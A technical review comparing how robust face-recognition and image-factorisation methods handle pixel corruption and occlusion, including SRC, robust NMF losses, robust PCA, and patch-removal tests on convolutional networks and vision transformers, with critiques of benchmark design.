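Suppose the training set has 717 face images of 96 × 84 = 8,064 pixels each. SRC turns each image into a column and sets the columns side by side in a matrix A. It then describes a test image y as

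y = Ax + e

where x holds 717 weights, one per training image, and e holds 8,064 pixel errors. With 8,781 unknowns and only 8,064 equations, infinitely many pairs of x and e fit exactly. One of them sets every weight to zero and treats the whole face as an error.

SRC chooses the pair that minimises

‖x‖₁ + ‖e‖₁

where ‖·‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of absolute values. Researchers usually scale every image to unit length first. Treating a whole face as an error then costs up to √8,064 ≈ 90, while a mix of similar faces costs about 1 plus any remaining errors. It is therefore cheaper to use the training images for everything they can reproduce and leave the rest to the error term.

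The L1 norm also allows solutions in which most weights are zero. One weight of 1 has the same L1 norm as ten weights of 0.1, but its sum of squares is ten times as large. Unlike the L1 norm, a penalty on squares therefore favours spreading the weight over many images.

To identify the person, SRC computes a residual for each person i:

rᵢ = ‖y − e − Aᵢxᵢ‖₂

Here Aᵢ contains that person's training images, xᵢ contains the weights on those images, and ‖·‖₂ is length, the square root of the sum of squares. SRC picks the person with the smallest residual. Since y − e equals Ax, the residual is the length of the combined contribution of other people's images to the rebuilt face.

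Plain least squares chooses the weights x that minimise ‖y − Ax‖₂, with no separate error term. It then picks the person i with the smallest ‖y − Aᵢxᵢ‖₂.

### Absolute and squared error

A simpler version of the earlier five-pixel example shows why a wrong pixel affects the fit more under squared error than under absolute error. Suppose all five pixels should equal the weight, whose true value is 2, but one is wrong, so the pixels are 2, 2, 2, 10 and 2. Minimising the squared error gives their mean, 3.6, while minimising the absolute error gives their median, 2. If the wrong pixel were 1,000 instead of 10, the mean would rise to 201.6 and the median would still be 2.

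Minimizing absolute error can give the right answer even when most pixels are wrong, provided the errors fall on both sides of the true value. If the true value is 2 and three of the five pixels are wrong, at 10, 12 and −6, the median is still 2. (Subtracting the mean brightness can make pixel values negative.) But if the three wrong pixels are all 10, the median is 10.

The same reasoning applies to a full-size image. Suppose 90% of 8,064 pixels are wrong and each error is equally likely to be positive or negative. The numbers of positive and negative errors typically differ by about √7,258 ≈ 85, far fewer than the 806 intact pixels, so the median stays at the true value. If all the errors had the same sign, the median would be wrong once they affected more than half of the pixels. SRC fits hundreds of weights rather than one, so errors can distort the fit in many more ways, and its limit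 is lower than this example suggests.

### Results on Extended Yale B

Wright and colleagues ran SRC and two versions of least squares on the same faces, with the same kinds of damage. The second version of least squares adds images of grey boxes to the training images, so that the boxes can approximate an occluding object in the fit. All three methods scored 100% on undamaged images.

| Damage level | SRC, pixels | Least squares, pixels | SRC, block | Least squares, block | Least squares with boxes, block |
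|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 95.4% | 97.8% |
| 30% | 100% | 99.6% | 98.5% | 87.4% | 92.7% |
| 40% | 100% | 96.2% | 90.3% | 76.8% | 82.6% |
| 50% | 100% | 83.4% | 65.3% | 60.9% | 66.2% |
| 60% | 99.3% | 59.4% | – | – | – |
| 70% | 90.7% | 38.9% | – | – | – |
| 80% | 37.5% | 15.9% | – | – | – |
| 90% | 7.1% | 8.2% | – | – | – |

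Least squares does better under pixel corruption than the one-weight example might suggest. The random replacement values average mid-grey, so a face with half its pixels overwritten is, on average, the same face at half contrast. Least squares can still identify the right person from this faded face until the random variation around it becomes too strong. Adding the box images changed accuracy with corrupted pixels by about 2 points at most.

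SRC's advantage also depends heavily on how the damage is arranged. It leads plain least squares by 52 points at 70% pixel corruption, but by at most 13.5 points at any level of block occlusion. At 50% block occlusion, least squares with boxes is slightly ahead of SRC. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 453 images, so the difference would be four images, too few to show that either method is better.

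### Random positions and worst cases

The theory of L1 minimisation has two thresholds for how many errors the method can correct. Below the weak threshold, it corrects almost every pattern of errors at random positions. Below the strong threshold, which is lower, it corrects every pattern. A pattern that the method cannot correct lowers the strong threshold even if errors at random positions would almost never form it.

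Solid blocks are patterns of this rare kind. A 96 × 84 image contains about 17 million rectangles, but there are more than 10^2,400 ways to choose half of its pixels. A random draw will practically never produce a rectangle, so we learn almost nothing from a test with scattered pixels about how the method handles a solid block.

SRC breaks down when about 60% of scattered pixels are corrupted or a block covers about 30% of the image, which fits this pattern. Wright and colleagues read both figures from accuracy curves, so neither is a proven limit for face images.

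*Randomized Face Recognition on Partially Occluded Images* (2012) puts the failure point at 33% when the occlusion is a single connected region, but SRC still identified 90.3% of faces at 40% occlusion. Recovering every weight exactly is harder than identifying the person, which only requires the right person's residual to be the smallest.

### Correcting errors in most of the image

The theory available when SRC appeared could not explain why it tolerated so much pixel corruption. An earlier L1 method first multiplies the equations by a matrix that cancels A, then solves for the errors e alone. In simulations with 500 equations in *Dense Error Correction via ℓ1-Minimization* (Wright and Ma, 2008), that method broke down at around 40% corruption, while solving for x and e together still usually worked beyond 60%.

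Wright and Ma proved a striking result about the joint method. Choose any share of corrupted pixels below 100%. As the number of pixels, m, grows, the probability that minimising ‖x‖₁ + ‖e‖₁ recovers x exactly approaches 1, however large the errors are. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The training images vary randomly around a common average, following a Gaussian distribution with a small enough spread.
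- The number of training images grows in proportion to m.
- The correct weights are zero or positive, and the number of non-zero weights grows more slowly than m.
- The positions and signs of the errors are random.
- The intact pixels contain no noise.

Faces satisfy the first assumption only roughly, but they resemble one another closely. In the Extended Yale B images that Wright and Ma examined, every face had a cosine similarity of at least 0.723 with the average face, where 1 means an identical direction. Wright and Ma call the tight bundle of training images a "bouquet". The limit on non-zero weights is also reasonable, because representing a new photograph should require only the few training images of the same person.

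The other assumptions are harder to satisfy. Wright and Ma say that the method generally doesn't recover weights of arbitrary sign in this model, yet the SRC formula above allows negative weights. Uniform noise produces both positive and negative errors, but a black block makes almost every covered pixel too dark, so the theorem gives no guarantee for block occlusion.

The theorem also describes behaviour in a limit, and an image of 8,064 pixels may be far from that limit. SRC's accuracy falls to 37.5% at 80% corruption. At 90%, only 806 intact pixels remain to determine 717 weights, so even a method given the locations of the corrupted pixels would have few more pixels than weights. Wright and colleagues say that the theory suggests, but does not prove, that L1 minimisation can correct large fractions of errors in their face test.

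Wright and Ma's simulations support the predicted effect of size. As they increased m from 100 to 1,600, the method could correct a larger share of errors. When they instead kept the number of non-zero weights at 5% of m, the breakdown point settled near 60% as m grew.

They also tested real faces at four resolutions, from 34 × 30 pixels with 4 people to 96 × 84 with 38. The correctable share again rose with size. However, each test image was an exact mix of seven training photographs of one person, with corruption added, so the linear model was true by construction. The experiment supports using high-resolution images but doesn't test whether new photographs fit the model.

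### The dispute over the linear model and the L1 norm

Shi, Eriksson and colleagues (2011), in *Is face recognition really a compressive sensing problem?*, questioned both the linear model and the need for the L1 norm. To test the model, they put 2,600 AR images, 26 of each of 100 people, in one matrix. If 13 photographs of a person were enough to reproduce that person's other 13, the matrix would have a rank of at most 1,300. Its singular values, which measure how much the images vary in each independent direction, should then drop sharply after the 1,300th, but Shi and colleagues found no such drop.

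Wright and colleagues replied that the model concerns the images of one person, whereas the matrix also contains the variation between people. The matrix also includes disguised faces, which make up 12 of the 26 images per person and which SRC assigns partly to the error term. When they analysed each person separately, using the 14 undisguised images and allowing for sparse errors, six to nine directions were enough.

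The reply is convincing about the flaw in the test, but it also shows how carefully the training images have to be chosen. For one of their AR experiments, Wright and colleagues removed photographs with large changes of expression from the training set because those photographs don't fit the model.

Shi and colleagues also argued that sparse weights result from the method rather than from a property of faces. They compressed each image into fewer numbers, each a random mix of all the pixels, and looked for the weights with the smallest L1 norm that reproduced these numbers exactly. The weights were not sparse with 1,299 numbers per image and became sparse only with 300.

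This is weak evidence against sparsity, because the fit had no error term. Matching 1,299 noisy numbers exactly generally takes 1,299 training images, even if a handful would reproduce the face almost perfectly.

The sharpest disagreement was over the number of measurements. On disguised AR faces, Shi and colleagues reported about 40% accuracy for L1 minimisation with sunglasses and almost 80% for least squares with box images. But the L1 method used 300 random combinations of pixels, while least squares used all 19,800 pixels.

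Random mixing is especially harmful to SRC because it spreads each damaged pixel's error over all 300 numbers, leaving none free of error. A solution to 300 equations also needs at most 300 non-zero entries, but sunglasses covering 20% of the image damage about 3,960 pixels. When Wright and colleagues gave every method the full images, SRC scored 80% overall in a test made up mostly of disguises. Least squares scored 77.8% with box images and 68.5% without them.

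Shi and colleagues had a reason to try random mixes. In their original paper on SRC, Wright and colleagues had reported that random projections worked as well as conventional face features if there were enough of them. In a later reply, they explained that they had used random projections only on images without occlusion or corruption.

The two sides agree more than their exchange suggests. Shi and colleagues distinguish between applying the L1 norm to the weights and applying it to the pixel errors, and accept the second as a way to resist outliers. Wright and colleagues also attribute SRC's robustness to the error term. Neither argument requires sparse weights, so it remains unclear what the ‖x‖₁ term contributes.

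### Collaboration or sparse weights

Another explanation for SRC's accuracy is that it uses everyone's training images together. A few photographs of one person may not be enough to reproduce a new photograph of them, but different people's faces have much in common, so other people's images can supply what is missing. Researchers call this collaborative representation. It works with a squared penalty on the weights, which makes them much faster to compute than in sparse coding.

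Shi and colleagues' results give some support to this view. Over ten random splits of AR, least squares with everyone's images averaged 95.9%, compared with 92.3% for a method that fits each person's images separately. On Extended Yale B, the averages were 98.9% and 96.9%. The first method had no sparsity penalty, so sparsity can't explain its lead. The gaps are modest, though, and the standard deviations across splits ranged from 1.4 to 4.2 points.

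A more direct test changes the penalty on the weights but treats pixel errors the same way. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Regularized Robust Coding for Face Recognition*, ran this test on damaged Extended Yale B faces, using Wright and colleagues' settings. Their method fits the image, assigns a pixel weight near zero where the error is large and near one elsewhere, then fits again. For damaged faces, they usually repeated this about 15 times.

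Yang and colleagues' weighting reduces the influence of gross errors more than SRC does. SRC minimises absolute error, which in an iteratively reweighted fit corresponds to giving each pixel a weight of 1/|error|. A badly damaged pixel therefore keeps some influence, and one that fits almost exactly can receive a very large weight. Yang and colleagues' weights stay between 0 and 1.

| Damage | SRC | Reweighted pixels, L1 penalty on x | Reweighted pixels, squared penalty on x |
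|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of pixels | 90.7% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 80% of pixels | 37.5% | 99.6% | 97.8% |
| 90% of pixels | 7.1% | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| 40% block | 90.3% | 96.7% | 97.6% |
| 50% block | 65.3% | 87.4% | 87.8% |

In most of these tests, accuracy depends far more on how a method treats pixel errors than on its penalty on the weights. At 80% pixel corruption, reweighting the pixels raises accuracy by about 60 points, while changing the penalty changes it by less than 2. The uncorrupted pixels still contain enough information to identify almost everyone, so SRC's sharp drop in accuracy between 70% and 80% corruption is a limit of that method.

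Yang and colleagues conclude that the squared penalty is as powerful as the L1 penalty when images have many pixels. In their test at 90% corruption, though, the L1 penalty led by 24 points, probably because few intact pixels remained for each weight. The L1 penalty also did better when they reduced undamaged Extended Yale B faces to 30 numbers each, scoring 91.3% compared with 71.6%. With 300 numbers, the gap was less than 1 point.

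This pattern may help explain why later studies disagree about sparsity. Wu, Jarich and colleagues (2014), in *Collaborative Representation for Classification, Sparse or Non-sparse?*, report that replacing the L1 penalty sometimes lowers accuracy, though non-sparse weights have a clearer advantage when the method also learns its dictionary. *Sparseness helps* (2015) found that sparsity contributes to accuracy, and combined sparse and dense weights in one classifier. Sparse weights probably help when there are few reliable measurements and matter much less when there are many.

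The squared penalty is still attractive because it is fast. In a timing test on disguised AR faces of 83 × 60 pixels, Yang and colleagues' version took about 2 seconds on average, while SRC took between 14 and 727 seconds, depending on the solver and the disguise.

### Using the position of damaged pixels

None of the methods above uses the fact that occluded pixels tend to be neighbours. Zhou and colleagues added this information by estimating a map of the occluded pixels along with the weights. For each person in the training set, their method:

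1. starts by assuming that every pixel is intact;
2. fits that person's training images to the pixels it currently labels intact, minimising absolute error and allowing no negative weights;
3. computes the error at every pixel and relabels the pixels as intact or occluded;
4. repeats the second and third steps until the labels settle, usually after five or six rounds.

For each person, it then divides the total absolute error over the intact pixels by the square of the number of intact pixels, and picks the person with the lowest result. Without the division, it could pick the wrong person by labelling nearly every pixel occluded and fitting the few remaining ones well. On 96 × 84 face images, the whole procedure took about 0.3 seconds per person in the training set, or roughly 11 seconds per test image for 38 people.

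The relabelling step uses a Markov random field, a probability model in which each pixel's label depends on its neighbours' labels. Each pair of neighbouring pixels adds λ to a label map's score if their labels agree and subtracts λ if they differ. The score also depends on whether each pixel's error exceeds a threshold τ, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. The graph cuts algorithm then finds the map with the highest score.

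If λ = 3 and τ = 0.05, labelling a pixel with a large error as occluded adds log(1/0.05) ≈ 3 to the score, but each border between an occluded and an intact pixel subtracts 2λ = 6. An isolated bad pixel has four such borders, so labelling it occluded lowers the score by 24 − 3 = 21. The method therefore leaves it in the fit, where minimising absolute error limits its influence. Labelling a k × k square of bad pixels as occluded adds 3k² and subtracts 24k, so the method does this only if the square is more than 8 pixels wide.

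With λ = 3 and a single block showing a baboon, the method identified every face up to 60% occlusion. Its accuracy fell to 99.7% at 70% occlusion, 88.5% at 80% and 40.3% at 90%. On the same images, SRC's accuracy was below 50% by 70% occlusion. In a separate test at up to 60% occlusion, the method perfectly rejected people who were absent from the training set.

These scores are not directly comparable with the block results in the earlier table. Zhou and colleagues used 935 training images, including some in harsh lighting, and 303 test images, many in mild lighting. Wright and colleagues trained on milder lighting and tested on harsher lighting, which is harder.

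Setting λ = 0, which makes the method ignore neighbours, lowered accuracy at 80% occlusion by only about 8 points, to roughly 80%. Most of the improvement over SRC must therefore come from parts of the method other than the neighbour rule, such as discarding pixels with large errors instead of limiting their influence, or fitting each person separately.

The best value of λ depends on the shape of the damage. Setting λ = 3 helped with one large block, but when many small blocks together covered 80% of each face, it identified 85% to 87% of faces, depending on block size, while λ = 0, which ignores neighbours, identified 89% to 92%. Small blocks leave narrow gaps of intact pixels between them, and a high λ penalizes labelling these gaps as intact, so the method probably discards much of the remaining face. The moderate setting from the earlier comparison of block sizes, λ = 2, beat both, but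 Zhou and colleagues found it by comparing results on the test images. A user who doesn't know the shape of the occlusion in advance would have to choose λ without such a comparison.

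## Matrix factorisation when the training images are damaged too

Unlike SRC, matrix factorisation learns its building blocks from the training images. If those images are damaged, some of the damage can end up in the building blocks and therefore in the representation of every image, including the intact ones.

### Two ways to split a collection

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates the matrix of images, V, by the product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

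V ≈ WH

Each column of W is a basis image, and each column of H holds one photograph's coefficients. The method can add basis images but never subtract them, so the basis images often look like parts of faces.

The usual algorithm alternates between improving H with W fixed and improving W with H fixed until the error stops falling, which may happen before it reaches the best solution.

Robust principal component analysis (robust PCA) writes V = L + S, where L is the low-rank part and S is the sparse part that contains the damage. It minimises

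‖L‖\* + λ‖S‖₁

where ‖L‖\*, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values of L, and λ sets the price of treating a pixel as damaged. Guan, Tao and colleagues (2012), in *MahNMF*, present NMF with an absolute-error loss as a close relative, with WH as the low-rank part and V − WH as the sparse part.

### How damage gets into the basis

Suppose ten photographs should all have the value 100 at one pixel, but blocks of value 550 cover that pixel in three of them. If every coefficient is 1, minimising squared error sets the basis image to the mean, 235, at that pixel. All ten reconstructions are then far too bright there, although seven of the photographs were intact. Minimising absolute error gives the median, which stays at 100 unless blocks cover the pixel in at least half of the photographs.

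The algorithm may also use whole basis images to represent damage. A large bright block adds so much error that using a basis image to reproduce blocks may reduce the total error more than using it for another feature of the face. Fogel, Geissler and Luta (2025), in *The Target Polish*, ran ordinary NMF on face images with white blocks and tracked the error between its reconstructions and the undamaged originals. The error fell quickly, then rose to a plateau, as one would expect if the algorithm learned the faces first and the blocks afterwards.

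### The weight of a large error

Robust versions of NMF replace squared error with a loss that gives less weight to badly fitted pixels. Guan and colleagues compare these losses by the weight each gives to an error. In the table, e is the size of the error and c is a scale setting. The last column compares an error of 400 with an error of 20 in the same image, for c = 20.

| Loss | Weight on an error of size e | Weight at 400 divided by weight at 20 |
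|---|---|---|
| Squared | 1 | 1 |
| L2,1 | 1 / length of the image's whole error vector | 1 |
| L1 | 1/e | 0.05 |
| Huber | 1 up to c, then c/e | 0.05 |
| Cauchy | 1 / (1 + (e/c)²) | 0.005 |
| Correntropy | exp(−e²/2c²) | practically 0 |
| Truncated Cauchy | same as Cauchy up to a cutoff, then 0 | 0 |

A pixel's influence on the fit is its weight times its error. Under squared loss, an error of 400 has 20 times the influence of an error of 20. The two have equal influence under L1 and Huber loss, while under Cauchy loss the larger error has a tenth of the influence of the smaller one.

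The L2,1 loss gives every pixel in an image the same weight, so it can reduce the influence of a badly damaged image but not of a damaged region within an image. If all the images contain the same amount of damage, their weights are nearly equal and the loss behaves much like squared error.

The truncated Cauchy method recalculates its error cutoff as the fit improves. It takes the smaller half of the errors, computes their mean and standard deviation, and rejects errors more than three standard deviations from that mean. If the smaller half has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, the cutoff is 14. The rule relies on at least half of the pixels being intact.

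### Turning clusters into an accuracy

Factorisation studies often measure clustering instead of recognition, without giving the algorithm the people's identities. K-means, a standard clustering method, sorts the columns of H into as many groups as there are people, and the experimenter then matches each group to a person. Peng and colleagues define accuracy using the one-to-one matching that labels the most photographs correctly.

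Take 12 photographs, four each of persons X, Y and Z:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cluster 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Cluster 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The best matching assigns cluster 1 to X, cluster 2 to Y and cluster 3 to Z. With this matching, 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 photographs are correctly labelled, or 67%.

Choosing the best matching of clusters to people after clustering also raises the accuracy of a random clustering. Randomly dividing ORL's 400 photographs into 40 equal groups would give an accuracy of 2.5% with a matching fixed in advance, but roughly 15% with the best one. Accuracies below 20% on ORL are therefore close to chance.

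### Salt-and-pepper noise on ORL

Guan and colleagues damaged all 400 ORL photographs, at 32 × 32 pixels, and factorised them without a separate test set. Besides clustering accuracy, they measured relative reconstruction error, which is the distance between WH and the undamaged images divided by the length of the undamaged images. A method that reproduces the noise therefore scores badly.

| Corrupted pixels | Squared | L2,1 | L1 | Correntropy | Truncated Cauchy |
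|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.4% | 16.4% | 11.5% | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| 20% | 20.3% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| 30% | 24.4% | 23.3% | 13.3% | 13.9% | 11.8% |
| 40% | 28.3% | 26.6% | 16.8% | 18.9% | 12.4% |
| 50% | 31.5% | 29.5% | 22.5% | 28.5% | 23.0% |
| 60% | 24.3% | 31.9% | 29.6% | 39.1% | 35.3% |

Up to 20% corruption, L1 performs as well as truncated Cauchy or slightly better. Truncation helps at 30% and 40%, but its advantage disappears at 50%, where the cutoff rule reaches its limit. At 60%, at least a fifth of the "smaller half" of the errors must come from corrupted pixels, so the rule can no longer use that half to estimate ordinary errors. Guan and colleagues report that every method fails at clustering by this point.

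The squared-loss entry of 24.28 at 60% is probably a misprint. The error rises at every earlier step, and nothing about squared loss would make it fall by seven points as more noise is added. A value of 34.28 would fit the trend.

*Analysis of the robustness of NMF algorithms* (2021) compares three versions of NMF in a smaller test on ORL and Extended Yale B. It reports that accuracy drops steeply above 40% salt-and-pepper noise, roughly the same threshold as in the larger test.

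### Blocks with an impossible value

For the block test, Guan and colleagues placed a b × b square at a random position in each photograph and filled it with the value 550. The table gives clustering accuracy. The third column is calculated assuming that every position inside the frame is equally likely.

| b | Area covered | Photographs with the centre covered | L1 | Cauchy | Correntropy | Truncated Cauchy |
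|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8% | 19% | 17.7% | 19.3% | 58.5% | 57.8% |
| 12 | 14.1% | 33% | 17.3% | 18.6% | 56.1% | 58.2% |
| 14 | 19.1% | 54% | 17.7% | 19.0% | 26.9% | 55.4% |
| 16 | 25.0% | 89% | 17.4% | 18.4% | 21.2% | 47.3% |
| 18 | 31.6% | 100% | 16.9% | 17.9% | 23.9% | 42.9% |
| 20 | 39.1% | 100% | 17.1% | 17.4% | 22.3% | 37.5% |
| 22 | 47.3% | 100% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 25.4% | 30.1% |

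The L1 loss scores close to chance even with the smallest block. It does no better than k-means applied directly to the pixels, which scores 17.2% at b = 10. The squared, L2,1 and Huber losses fail in the same way.

Guan and colleagues ran both Cauchy versions with the same algorithm, so the Cauchy column isolates the effect of the cutoff. At b = 10, rejecting large errors instead of giving them low weight raises accuracy from 19.3% to 57.8%. Ordinary NMF scored 53.5% on undamaged ORL faces in Peng and colleagues' experiments, so the smallest blocks probably reduce truncated Cauchy's accuracy only slightly.

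Correntropy matches truncated Cauchy up to b = 12, then performs far worse. Guan and colleagues attribute this to the influence that extreme errors keep under correntropy. But correntropy gives such errors almost no weight unless the scale setting is large, so the way the program chooses the scale, or the solution it starts from, must also matter. Another possible cause is that at b = 14, blocks cover the central pixels in more than half of the photographs, so a method that follows the majority will learn the block there instead of the face. This affects only about 60 of the 1,024 pixels, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

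When the blocks are as large as b = 22, every block hides the middle of the frame, so the training images contain no information about it and no loss can recover it. Part of the decline in the last column must come from this.

The fill value of 550 makes the test images unlike any real photograph. An 8-bit image can't contain values above 255, so a program could find every damaged pixel by looking for them, then use a masked factorisation. The comparison is fair in that all the methods received the same images, but it favours methods that discard errors because they are very large.

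Filling the blocks with 550 instead of white (255) also means that reproducing them reduces the error more. For a face with a typical pixel value of 120 and an average error of 12 on its 924 visible pixels, the absolute error on those pixels totals about 11,000. A 10 × 10 block of 550s adds 43,000, or about 80% of the new total, while a white block would add 13,500, or about 55%. Under squared error, the block accounts for over 90% of the total in both cases.

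Fogel and colleagues used white blocks on ORL but do not state their size. Ordinary NMF scored 20% to 22%, Huber 21% and correntropy 42%. Squared and Huber losses therefore fail even when the fill is a possible pixel value. L1 treats large errors much as Huber does, so it would probably fail on white blocks too.

*Analyze the robustness of three NMF algorithms* (2023) uses a 10 × 10 block with the value 0.5, which is mid-grey if pixel values run from 0 to 1. When the block covers skin of similar brightness, the error is too small for any cutoff to catch. The block also distorts the basis less than a fill of 550 does, so a method's ranking with that fill is a poor predictor of how it would do with mid-grey blocks.

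Guan and colleagues found a much smaller gap between losses in their own test with real disguises. They used matrix factorisation to reduce each AR photograph to 200 coefficients, which they classified with SRC. They trained on the first session and tested on the second, so both sets included disguises.

| Method | All test images | Scarves | Sunglasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated Cauchy | 90.0% | 90.7% | 77.0% |
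| L1 | 87.2% | 84.7% | 76.3% |
| Correntropy | 82.5% | 82.3% | 60.3% |
| Squared | 80.4% | 79.3% | 58.7% |
| Huber | 48.9% | 48.3% | 29.3% |

L1 trails truncated Cauchy by 40 points on the smallest artificial blocks but by less than 3 points on the AR photographs. For faces with sunglasses, the difference is two photographs out of 300. The tasks differ in other ways, since the AR test uses identities to classify the images, but the block test clearly overstates how much worse L1 is in practice.

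The same experiment included Zhou and colleagues' method, which labels occluded pixels in the test image but does not account for disguises in the training images. It scored 78.9% overall and 51.7% on sunglasses. The factorisations had an advantage over it because they learned their basis from all the photographs, including the test images.

### The loss is only part of the method

Huber's weights resemble those of L1 for large errors, so its poor result on AR is hard to explain by the weights. But the algorithms also differed, and the algorithm can matter as much as the loss. Seraghiti, Dubrulle and colleagues (2026), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization in the Component-Wise L1 Norm for Sparse Data*, proved that finding the best L1 factorisation is NP-hard even with a single basis image, a case that is easy with squared error. No known fast algorithm is therefore guaranteed to find the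 best L1 factorisation.

Fogel and colleagues' method gives a direct example. It uses existing weights, such as those from correntropy, but applies them to the data. Each pixel becomes a weighted average of its own value and the median of the whole collection:

new value = weight × old value + (1 − weight) × median

If the median is 110, a white pixel with a weight of 0.01 becomes 111.45. A fast algorithm for ordinary NMF then factorises the repaired images, and the method updates the repairs from time to time. The method ends with a short run of weighted NMF on the original data.

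With correntropy weights, this procedure scored 69.7% on ORL faces with white blocks, compared with 41.8% for the standard weighted algorithm, and was about eight times as fast. But on Extended Yale B it scored 27.6%, compared with 29.7% for the standard algorithm, so the large gain may be specific to ORL.

Guan and colleagues anticipated this objection and reran the competing losses on AR with their own type of algorithm. They report that truncated Cauchy still performed best. This result supports their loss on real disguises, but it doesn't show how much of the gap on artificial blocks comes from the algorithm.

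### Why robust PCA needs scattered errors

The standard recovery theorem for robust PCA guarantees that the method separates L from S exactly, with high probability, if L has low enough rank and the damage is sparse enough. The theorem also assumes that the damaged entries lie at random positions in the matrix, and that L is not concentrated in a few pixels or a few images.

Both assumptions prevent the two parts from looking alike. Suppose a block covers the same 100 pixels in all 400 photographs and raises each pixel by the same amount d. The damage is sparse, affecting only 10% of the entries, but it is also low-rank, because one basic image of the block reproduces all of it.

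With 1,024 pixels per image, the usual choice of λ is 1/√1024 = 1/32. Putting the block in S adds 100 × 400 × d/32 = 1,250d to the objective, while putting it in L adds at most √(100 × 400) × d = 200d to the nuclear norm. Minimising the objective therefore puts the block in L, as if it were part of every face.

If the same number of damaged pixels are scattered independently in each photograph, no small set of basic images can reproduce them. The nuclear norm of the damage is then roughly 3,600d, while the penalty for putting it in S is still 1,250d, so the total penalty is smaller with the damage in S.

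Blocks that move from image to image fall between these cases. They damage neighbouring pixels together, so a few smooth patterns can approximate part of the damage, but a single basic image can't reproduce all of it. Aligned sunglasses are closer to the fixed block because they cover nearly the same pixels in every photograph where they appear.

The method may still work without the guarantee. Guan and colleagues write that L1 and nuclear-norm minimisation cannot handle contiguous occlusion, but robust PCA's accuracy declined only gradually in Yin and colleagues' ORL test. That test used moving blocks with ordinary pixel values and a classifier that was given the training identities.

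### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent factorisation studies have changed the methods more than the tests. Fogel and colleagues still use ORL and Extended Yale B with white blocks and white pixels, each at a single level that they don't state. *Data-Adaptive Transformed Bilateral Tensor Low-Rank Representation for Clustering* (2025) varies the noise from 0% to 35% on four image sets, also including ORL and Extended Yale B. *Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Nonlinear Matrix Decompositions* (2025) measures how well squared and absolute error restore handwritten digits with up to 20% salt-and-pepper noise. On ORL, the differences between robust losses became clear only above 20%.

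*Robust Orthogonal NMF with Label Propagation for Image Clustering* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider range of images, including faces, objects and digits. It adds Gaussian noise at levels from 10% to 70%, and also Poisson and salt-and-pepper noise, but does not occlude blocks. The method is also given labels for 30% of the images and a graph linking similar images, so its scores do not measure the robustness of the loss alone. On one set of object photographs, removing the graph lowered the accuracy of one version of the method from 92.2% to 21.3%.

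Seraghiti and colleagues address false zeros, which the older tests do not distinguish from other damage. Their loss multiplies the error by a setting between 0 and 1 wherever the data contain a zero. When the setting is 1, the loss is ordinary L1, and when it is 0, every zero is treated as a missing value. This could help with black blocks or the black half of salt-and-pepper noise, but it would also ignore pixels that are genuinely black. Their experiments use mass-spectrometry images and text, not faces.

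Fogel and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both score the same images used to learn the factorisation, as Guan and colleagues did in their ORL tests. A low score can mean that the basis is damaged, or that the basis is sound but the damaged photographs have bad coefficients. Testing the basis on separate clean photographs would distinguish the two.

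## Convolutional networks and vision transformers with patches removed

Tests in 2021 that blanked out squares of photographs suggested that vision transformers tolerate missing patches and convolutional networks do not. The difference is much less clear in tests with newer convolutional networks and smaller squares.

### Random, salient and non-salient patches

Naseer and colleagues blackened squares on the same 14 × 14 grid from which the transformers make their tokens. They chose the squares in three ways:

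- **Random:** any squares, with accuracy averaged over five draws of the mask.
- **Salient:** the squares that together hold the top Q% of the foreground information.
- **Non-salient:** the squares that hold the lowest Q%.

The two targeted tests measured foreground information with DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, whose attention tends to focus on the main object. Q is a share of DINO's attention rather than of the image's area, so the three curves can't share a horizontal axis. A given Q always produces the same mask for a given photograph, so each targeted test needed only one run. Because DINO is a transformer, the patches it attends to may not be the ones that matter most to a convolutional network.

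With half of the squares removed at random, ResNet-50 scored 0.1% and DeiT-S scored 70%, while the larger DeiT-B fell only from 81.7% to 75.5%. With 90% removed, leaving about 20 of the 196 squares visible, DeiT-B still scored 37%. In the targeted tests, it scored 68% and 71% at the 50% setting. RegNetY, a stronger family of convolutional networks, did better than ResNet-50 but much worse than DeiT-T, the smallest DeiT transformer.

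Naseer and colleagues also compared each network's final features for the original photograph with its features for the damaged one. They rescaled both sets to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then averaged the products of corresponding features to get a correlation.

| Patches removed at random | ResNet-50 | T2T-24 | DeiT-B | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
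| 50% | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 75% | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

ResNet-50's low correlations show that its representation changes a great deal before the classifier, so the classifier alone doesn't cause the errors. A retrained classifier might still recover the object's identity from the changed representation.

### Attention as the explanation

Naseer and colleagues attribute the difference to self-attention, which lets a transformer give blank tokens little weight, while a convolutional filter has fixed weights. To check this, they put the same mask on every validation image and averaged DeiT-B's attention. The early layers attended to the whole image, while the later ones concentrated on the visible patches.

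This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since nobody changed the attention to see whether accuracy would fall. The explanation can't require every token to attend to the whole image, because Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows and averages all its tokens at the end, was also far more robust than ResNet-50.

In a better control that removed almost no content, Naseer and colleagues shrank each photograph to 128 × 128 pixels and put it in a corner of a black 224 × 224 frame. Two-thirds of the frame was black, but the whole object was still there at lower resolution. DeiT-S scored 62.9% on average and ResNet-50 scored 5.4%. Since DeiT-S recognised most of the small pictures, ResNet-50's low score must come from the black surroundings, the smaller scale of the object or both.

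Another experiment suggests that ResNet-50 is most fragile in its early layers, where errors have more layers left to spread through. Setting a random quarter of the features to zero before the first of its four main blocks reduced its accuracy to 0.1%. Doing the same before the second, third or fourth block reduced it to 45%, 69% or 74%, respectively.

### Newer convolutional networks

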